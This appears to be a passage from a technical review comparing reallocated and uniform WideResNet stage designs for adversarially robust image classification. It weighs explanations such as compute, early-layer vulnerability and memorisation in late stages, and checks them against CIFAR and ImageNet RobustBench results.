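Stronger regularisation can compete with reallocation on accuracy too. Wu and colleagues' automatic method, Width Adjusted Regularization, raises λ during training until the ratio of the clean loss to the penalty matches the best ratio found on a thin network. It gave the uniform WRN-34-10 an AutoAttack accuracy of 54.73%, while Hanxun Huang et al. report 53.46% for WRN-34-R with λ = 6 and nearly three times the compute. This comparison is only indicative because the two groups used different learning-rate schedules. The gain from a larger λ also depends on the attack. For WRN-34-10,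 raising λ from 6 to 18 added 2.1 pp under PGD, 1.4 under FAB and 0.6 under a CW attack. The benefit of a narrow last stage likewise shrank under stronger tests.

Hanxun Huang et al. present reconfiguration as an alternative to stronger regularisation. It could equally be a partial substitute, and finding out would require tuning λ separately for each shape.

### Width, depth and initialisation

Zhu and colleagues set out to reconcile theories that call width harmful with theories that call it necessary. Their measure is also named perturbation stability, but it is a different quantity, for which lower is better. It is the average change in the output, to first order, when the input moves to a random point nearby. For n fully connected layers of width h with He initialisation, d inputs and o outputs, they bound it, relative to the size of the perturbation, by a constant times

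$$\sqrt{\frac{n^3h}{d}}\;e^{-h/n^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}.$$

As the width h grows, the first term of the bound rises, peaks at h = n³/2 and then shrinks towards zero. Extra width therefore makes narrow networks less robust and wide ones more robust, until it stops mattering. Extra depth reduces robustness under He initialisation. Under LeCun initialisation, which uses half the variance, each added layer shrinks the bound and so improves robustness, but these networks are harder to train because the signal fades as it passes through the layers.

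Their experiments on handwritten digits used networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. The results show the predicted rise and fall with width and the opposite effects of depth under the two initialisations.

For ten layers, the peak is at a width of 500. For 34 layers it would be near 20,000, far beyond any WideResNet's channel count, so the formula, if it carried over, would imply narrowing every stage. The theory gives all hidden layers the same width, so it can't distinguish one stage from another. It also covers ordinary training in which the weights barely move, with random rather than adversarial perturbations. It is useful here mainly as a warning that claims such as "depth hurts" can reverse when the initial weights change.

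### More work at high resolution

A simpler explanation is that reallocation moves computation to the early stages, where the feature maps have higher resolution, and that robustness depends on that computation. Consistent with this, a uniform network with as much compute as WRN-34-R recovered much of WRN-34-R's lead.

A plausible explanation is that adversarial vulnerability arises mainly in the early layers. An attacker changes individual pixels slightly, and only the first layers process the image at full resolution. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained different portions of VGG and ResNet networks on adversarial or ordinary images. They concluded that the vulnerability is in the layers that extract low-level features, and that retraining only the later layers doesn't make a network robust. Once the early layers pass on distorted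 features, the later layers can't classify them consistently.

Peng and colleagues made a ResNet-50 more robust on ImageNet without changing its last stage. Widening the first convolution from 64 to 96 channels raised PGD-10 accuracy by 1.47 pp and added only 0.01 million parameters, while narrowing it to 32 channels lowered accuracy by 0.86 pp. They also replaced that convolution with one that cuts the image into 4×4 patches, and robust accuracy rose at every step, from 31.68% to 33.20%, as they reduced the spacing between patches from four pixels to one. The wider first convolution adds only about 2% to the network's compute, so where the compute is used seems to matter more than the total amount.

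Total compute can't fully explain the difference in robustness. The 5-5-1 and 10-10-4 networks were more robust than WRN-34-10 with less compute, and Shihua Huang et al. found shapes like 10-14-6 more robust than shapes like 10-6-14 at nearly equal compute. Those two shapes also have about the same Lipschitz bound at fixed σ, so the comparison counts against simple explanations based on either compute or the Lipschitz bound. It doesn't show whether the extra compute in stage 2 helps or the extra parameters in stage 3 hurt.

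### Late layers may memorise

The extra parameters could do harm through robust overfitting. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) resets the weights of selected stages of a ResNet-18 during adversarial training. Resetting the early stages often lowered robust accuracy on test images and left a larger gap between training and test, while resetting the third and fourth stages narrowed the gap. The paper's interpretation is that later stages have more capacity to memorise the training images.

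A smaller last stage may help because it has less capacity to memorise. Unlike the Lipschitz bound, this would explain why it helps to shrink the last stage in particular. If this explanation is right, robust overfitting should also decrease, which clearly happened in the narrowed DARTS network but not in WRN-34-R after SAT. WRN-34-R already has its advantage at the best checkpoint, so memorisation could explain that advantage only if it reduces robustness before overfitting becomes visible.

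### Regularising the deeper layers directly

If sensitivity builds up in the deeper layers, restraining those layers should help even if the network's shape stays the same. *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed, 2025) tests this on a small vision transformer with 12 blocks. The method skips blocks at random during training and skips later blocks more often. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attacks in the paper's table rose from 28.5% to 31.1%, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same.

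The result poorly supports the Lipschitz explanation. The average local Lipschitz constant they measured rose slightly, from 0.0111 to 0.0119. Their derivation also swaps the probability of skipping a block with the probability of keeping it, so their bound rises as the network skips more blocks. The schedule is unclear too, because their formula gives a 30% chance of skipping the last block but their worked example gives 10%. The example's values are almost those of the ordinary linear schedule they compare against, which scored only 24.1%. Either they trained with the formula's schedule, or two nearly identical schedules gave scores 7 points apart.

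*DeepDefense* (2025) instead suggests that the layers nearest the input matter more for robustness. It adds a penalty that ties a layer's features to the gradient of the loss. Applying the penalty to the first three convolutional layers gave the most robust network, but most of the benefit came from the first layer.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Five networks would go a long way, all with five blocks per stage. Four of them have widths 17-17-17, 20-20-8, 20-8-20 and 8-20-20, and each needs about 19G FLOPs. The fifth, 20-20-20, needs about 27G and differs from 20-20-8 (which is WRN-34-R) only in its last stage. The explanations predict different outcomes for two of the comparisons:

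| Explanation | 20-20-8 against 20-20-20 | 20-20-8 against 17-17-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | less robust | equal |
| Work at high resolution | equal | more robust |
| A large last stage does harm | more robust | more robust |
| A large last stage needs a higher λ | more robust at λ = 6, equal at each network's best λ | the lead shrinks at each network's best λ |

The 20-8-20 and 8-20-20 networks test whether the position of the smaller stage matters. Their compute and Lipschitz bounds are close to those of 20-20-8, so if either quantity determined robustness, all three networks would be about equally robust.

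Each network would need to be trained with several values of λ, with the best value chosen on validation images, and then scored with AutoAttack. Four values and three seeds would require 60 training runs. Shihua Huang et al. trained 855 networks for their two grids, though most were smaller. Comparing the best and last checkpoints of the same runs would also show whether the harm from a large last stage grows during training, as we would expect if memorisation caused it.

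Training 20-20-20 with a cap on the largest singular values of its last-stage layers would test the Lipschitz explanation, because the cap would reduce that stage's sensitivity while keeping all its channels. If sensitivity is the cause, the capped network should be as robust as 20-20-8.

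## Do the gains last with more data, longer training and larger models?

Most of the comparisons so far used networks trained for about 100 epochs on CIFAR's own 50,000 images. Researchers who want the highest robust accuracy train for longer and add images from outside the dataset, and both changes greatly improve uniform WideResNets. If uniform networks gain more from these changes than reallocated ones, a smaller last stage matters less in practice than the early results suggested. Robust accuracies below are AutoAttack scores unless another attack is named.

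### 500,000 extra images

Hanxun Huang et al. also trained their two main networks with 500,000 extra images. On CIFAR-10, the uniform WRN-34-12 reached 60.96% and WRN-34-R reached 61.56%. This gain of 0.60 pp is smaller than the three they found on CIFAR-10 without extra images (0.85 to 1.63 pp), and WRN-34-R still needs twice the compute.

Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from training as the final network, helped more than the change of shape. It raised WRN-34-R's score by a further 0.98 percentage points, to 62.54%. This score isn't comparable with the uniform network's 60.96%, which doesn't include averaging.

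Better training methods have also brought smaller uniform networks to the same level of robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a uniform WRN-34-10 at 62.83% and a WRN-28-10 at 62.76%, both trained with extra real images. The first uses about a third of WRN-34-R's compute, and the second about a quarter.

### RobustResNets under a 400-epoch recipe

Shihua Huang et al. tested their networks with a heavier training recipe that follows earlier work on uniform WideResNets. It uses TRADES for 400 epochs instead of 100, with weight averaging and batches of 512 images. Some runs added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images. The others used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image onto another.

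RobustResNet-A1, with 19.2 million parameters, reached 63.70% with the extra images. That is 1.2 pp above WRN-34-R with weight averaging, at about a quarter of the compute. Without extra images, the largest network, RobustResNet-A4, reached 61.10%. A4 has 147 million parameters. The paper's text gives 39.4 million, but that is its compute in billions of FLOPs.

These scores are high for their time, but the lead over uniform networks of similar compute is smaller than it was with the basic recipe:

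| Training on CIFAR-10 | FLOPs | Uniform network | Reallocated network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | about 5G | WRN-28-10, 51.66% | RobustResNet-A1, 54.42% | 2.76 pp |
| 100 epochs | about 40G | WRN-70-16, 52.80% | RobustResNet-A4, 56.29% | 3.49 pp |
| 400 epochs, CutMix | about 5G | WRN-28-10, 57.50% | RobustResNet-A1, 59.39% | 1.89 pp |
| 400 epochs, CutMix | about 40G | WRN-70-16, 60.07% | RobustResNet-A4, 61.10% | 1.03 pp |
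| Extra real images | about 5G | WRN-28-10, 62.80% | RobustResNet-A1, 63.70% | 0.90 pp |
| Extra real images | about 40G | WRN-70-16, 65.88% | WRN-A4, 65.79% | −0.09 pp |

The last row, from RobustBench, is the most informative about stages because WRN-A4 keeps the ordinary residual block, so the new block should not contribute to its results. With 100 epochs and no extra data, WRN-A4 led WRN-70-16 by 1.8 pp under CW-40. With extra images, the two are tied on robust accuracy. WRN-A4 has 45% fewer parameters and 0.5 pp higher clean accuracy (91.58% against 91.10%), so reallocation still produced a smaller model of equal quality.

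Only the first two rows compare networks that one group trained with the same code. In the other rows, the uniform scores come from Gowal et al. and Rebuffi et al., who had tuned their recipes on uniform networks. Some of the decline could therefore reflect better tuning of the uniform networks.

The uniform networks also gain more from size when the training is heavier. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 1.1 pp with the basic recipe, 2.6 pp with 400 epochs and CutMix, and 3.1 pp with extra images. Going from RobustResNet-A1 to A4 added 1.9 pp and 1.7 pp in the first two settings. The reallocated networks looked so efficient because uniform networks seemed to stop gaining robustness as they grew, but that finding depended partly on the short basic recipe.

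### Millions of generated images

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images, and one trained on CIFAR-10 can generate any number of new labelled examples without an outside dataset. Peng and colleagues applied their design rules to three WideResNets and trained them with 1 million such images for 400 epochs. They also used 50 million images, but only for the largest network and its redesigned version, because of the computation required. The prefix Ra marks the redesigned networks, which have about as many parameters as the originals.

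The redesign changes more than the stages:

- the first layer has 96 output channels instead of 16;
- each block has a squeeze-and-excitation module;
- SiLU replaces ReLU;
- most of the blocks move to stages 1 and 2, and the whole network becomes deeper and narrower.

The last stage is shallower but no narrower relative to the others, because the channels still double from stage to stage. These networks therefore test the original finding on depth but not on width.

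The table shows the gains in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. The share of parameters and the compute come from counting convolutions, assuming stage 1 works on the full 32×32 grid, as in an ordinary WideResNet.

| Original | Depth of the Ra version | Parameters in stage 3 | Compute relative to original | Gain, SAT, no extra images | Gain, 1M images | Gain, 50M images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
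| WRN-28-10 | 14-16-3 | 37% | 1.9× | 3.51 pp | 3.45 pp | |
| WRN-34-12 | 18-20-5 | 44% | 1.7× | 2.43 pp | 2.88 pp | |
| WRN-70-16 | 30-31-10 | 51% | 1.6× | 1.94 pp | 1.31 pp | 0.38 pp |

Peng and colleagues describe the improvement as a consistent 1 to 3 pp, but the AutoAttack gain is below 1 pp in five of their 14 CIFAR-10 comparisons. The gain also varies widely with the training loss. Without extra images, WRN-28-10 gained 3.51 pp with SAT but only 0.31 pp with TRADES and 0.51 pp with MART.

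With 1 million images, the extra compute doesn't explain the whole gain. Ra WRN-28-10 scored 65.11% with about 9.8G FLOPs, while the uniform WRN-34-12 scored 62.83% with 9.6G. Ra WRN-28-10 therefore led by 2.3 pp at nearly equal compute, with little more than half the parameters. Ra WRN-34-12 also beat the uniform WRN-70-16, 65.71% to 65.02%, with less than half the compute.

It is unknown how much of that lead comes from the stages, because Peng and colleagues published no heavily trained CIFAR network in which only the stages changed. They tested squeeze-and-excitation separately on a smaller network, WRN-22-10, with SAT. The module added 0.75 pp, about a quarter of the 2.92 pp the full redesign gained on that network. SiLU may contribute more under heavy training. Shihua Huang et al. found that it rarely beat ReLU with their 100-epoch recipe but did beat it with their 400-epoch one.

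With 50 million images, the gain for WRN-70-16 is 1.39 pp under PGD-20 but only 0.38 pp under AutoAttack, so the redesigned network's advantage again looks larger under the weaker attack. Clean accuracy is nearly the same (93.27% against 93.25%). Peng and colleagues give one score for each network here. When Shihua Huang et al. repeated runs with a shorter recipe, AutoAttack scores had standard deviations of up to 0.3 pp, so a lead of 0.38 pp may be due to chance.

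### Size, data or a ceiling?

Larger network size is the best-supported cause of the shrinking gain. As the networks grow, the gain falls from 3.51 to 1.94 percentage points even without extra images, and from 3.45 to 1.31 points with 1 million extra images.

But the redesign also becomes milder as the networks grow. Ra WRN-28-10 cuts the last stage from 76% of the parameters to 37%, while Ra WRN-70-16 cuts it only to 51%. The uniform WRN-70-16 is already fairly deep, with 11 blocks per stage, so it had less to gain from becoming deeper and narrower. Its WD ratio is 35, closer than WRN-28-10's 60 to the recommended maximum of 13.5. The compute advantage also shrinks, from 1.9 to 1.6 times. A large part of the apparent effect of model size may therefore come from the smaller change to the network.

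Evidence is mixed on whether the gains last with more data. On CIFAR-10, the gain for the two smaller networks, WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-12, was about the same with 1 million added images, but for WRN-70-16 it shrank with each increase in data. On CIFAR-100, the gain rose with the added images, from 1.50 to 2.98 pp for WRN-28-10 and from 1.49 to 2.06 pp for WRN-34-12. The training runs also differed in length and probably in loss, so these changes can't be attributed to data alone.

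If a large last stage does harm by memorising training images, shrinking it should help less when the network sees 50 million different images, because it has much less opportunity to memorise them. The WRN-70-16 result fits this explanation, but the two smaller networks kept their gains. For those networks, 1 million images may not be enough to remove the effect.

A fixed limit that every good network approaches is the weakest explanation for the shrinking gains. With 1 million images, the Ra networks do flatten out, rising only from 65.11% to 66.33% robust accuracy as their parameters increase sevenfold, while the uniform networks rise from 61.66% to 65.02%. But 50 million images lifted the uniform WRN-70-16 to 70.69% and its redesigned version to 71.07%, so 66% was not a general limit. The redesign's lead shrank with more images, whereas it should have widened again if too little data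 had been holding the better architecture back. Having fewer errors left to remove doesn't explain the decline either, because the share of robust errors the redesign removed also fell, from 9% for WRN-28-10 to 4% for WRN-70-16 with 1 million images, and to just over 1% for WRN-70-16 with 50 million.

Training data now affects the scores much more than network shape does. RobustBench lists a uniform WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images at 67.31% robust accuracy. That is higher than Ra WRN-70-16 trained with 1 million, even though the uniform network has a seventh of the parameters.

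### What leads the CIFAR tables

The leading CIFAR-10 network in April 2026 was the uniform WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and co-authors, which reached 73.71% robust accuracy with 300 million generated images. Counting its convolutions gives about 366 million parameters, of which 279 million are in the last stage, more than in the whole of WRN-70-16.

The same network with an extra operator, MeanSparse, added after training ranks second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls it the most robust model, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. A stronger attack adapted to the operator lowers this to 73.10%, the figure RobustBench uses to rank it.

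Five of the 98 entries have a reduced last stage:

| Rank | Network | Robust accuracy | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ra WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 50M generated |
| 7 | Ra WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | 68.94% | 50M generated |
| 14 | WRN-A4 | 65.79% | real |
| 24 | WRN-34-R with weight averaging | 62.54% | real |
| 25 | WRN-34-R | 61.56% | real |

So reallocated networks are competitive, and one ranks directly ahead of the uniform network it modifies. The 2.6 pp gap between first and fourth place is weak evidence about shape, because the leader trained on 300 million generated images, six times as many as the fourth-place network. No reallocated network on the list trained on that many.

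The third-placed network, a WRN-82-8 also from Bartoldson and co-authors, scored 71.59%. With 13 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 8, it has roughly 79 million parameters and needs 11.5G FLOPs, less than a third of the compute of WRN-70-16. Its depth share is 0.62, close to the 0.7 that Shihua Huang et al. recommend and well above the 0.41 of WRN-70-16. Every stage has the same depth and widening factor, so this deep, narrow network reached the top of the table without a smaller last stage. It was also trained on 300 million images, which account for an unknown part of the score.

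In April 2026, a uniform WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, with 42.66% robust accuracy. None of the 38 entries on that leaderboard has a reduced last stage. Peng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 networks with only 1 million images, so they did not test their redesigned network with the best training recipe on that dataset.

According to Bunzel, the table's 98 CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, so its leaders in 2026 are the same as in 2024. The table can't show whether anyone has since tried a reallocated network with the heaviest training recipe.

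The reallocated networks may still be ahead on CIFAR-10 when training uses no extra real or generated images. Among the table's entries that list no such images, the highest score is 58.09%, by a uniform WRN-34-20. RobustResNet-A4, which isn't on the table, scores 61.10%, 3 pp higher. However, the same 400-epoch recipe had already taken a uniform WRN-70-16 to 60.07%, so most of that difference comes from the recipe.

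### What leads on ImageNet

The most robust ImageNet classifiers are no longer ordinary residual networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) lists a Swin-L, a transformer with four stages of decreasing resolution, first on RobustBench's ImageNet ranking. In February 2025, at least seven of the ranking's top 24 entries were ConvNeXts, Swins or models built on their weights, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

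These networks have a short last stage. According to Peng and colleagues, Swin divides compute among its stages in the ratio 1:1:3:1, or 1:1:9:1 in larger versions, and ConvNeXt adopted the same division. If channels double at each stage, a 1:1:9:1 layout puts two thirds of the four stages' parameters in the third stage and about 30% in the last, compared with 58% in the last stage of ResNet-50. The layout resembles the *RobArch* rule, in which stage 3 is more than three times as deep as stage 4.

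That agreement is only suggestive, because the proportions in Swin and ConvNeXt were chosen for clean accuracy and both families differ from ResNets in many other ways. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found large improvements in ConvNeXts and vision transformers from changing the training scheme and from replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutions.

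A plain vision transformer has no stages, since every block works on the same grid. The ViT-B/16 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* has 86.6 million parameters and reached 49.7% after 300 epochs. The largest network of Peng and colleagues, with 104 million parameters, reached 48.94%. An earlier ViT-B/16 in their comparison scored 34.62%, so a better recipe added about 15 pp for that architecture. Redesigning a ResNet added 6.5 to 9.2 pp with all the changes together.

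The redesign's gain shrank steadily with network size on CIFAR, but on ImageNet it was smallest for the middle pair of networks. Nobody in these studies trained the redesigned ResNets with the 300-epoch recipe, so it's unclear whether the ImageNet gain would last under heavier training.

### Why researchers keep the uniform WideResNet

The studies that challenge the uniform WideResNet describe it as a habit. Shihua Huang et al. write of a "prevailing convention" that favours wide networks, and Peng et al. point out that a 2016 design was still the most studied in adversarial training. Neither study cites a test in which uniform stages performed better.

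Researchers most likely keep using standard networks so that they can compare results. Someone proposing a new loss needs older scores on the same network, and 42 of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench use either WRN-28-10 or WRN-34-10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses WRN-34-10, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10. Unusual shapes also lack reference scores for other comparisons. Bunzel had to match the Ra WideResNet to the closest standard design when comparing robust models with ordinary ones.

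Network shapes also persist because training a leading network takes so much compute that later work often starts from published weights. MeanSparse modifies trained networks, and Wang freezes them and retrains only the classifier, explaining that most of these models are massive. Such methods keep the original network's shape.
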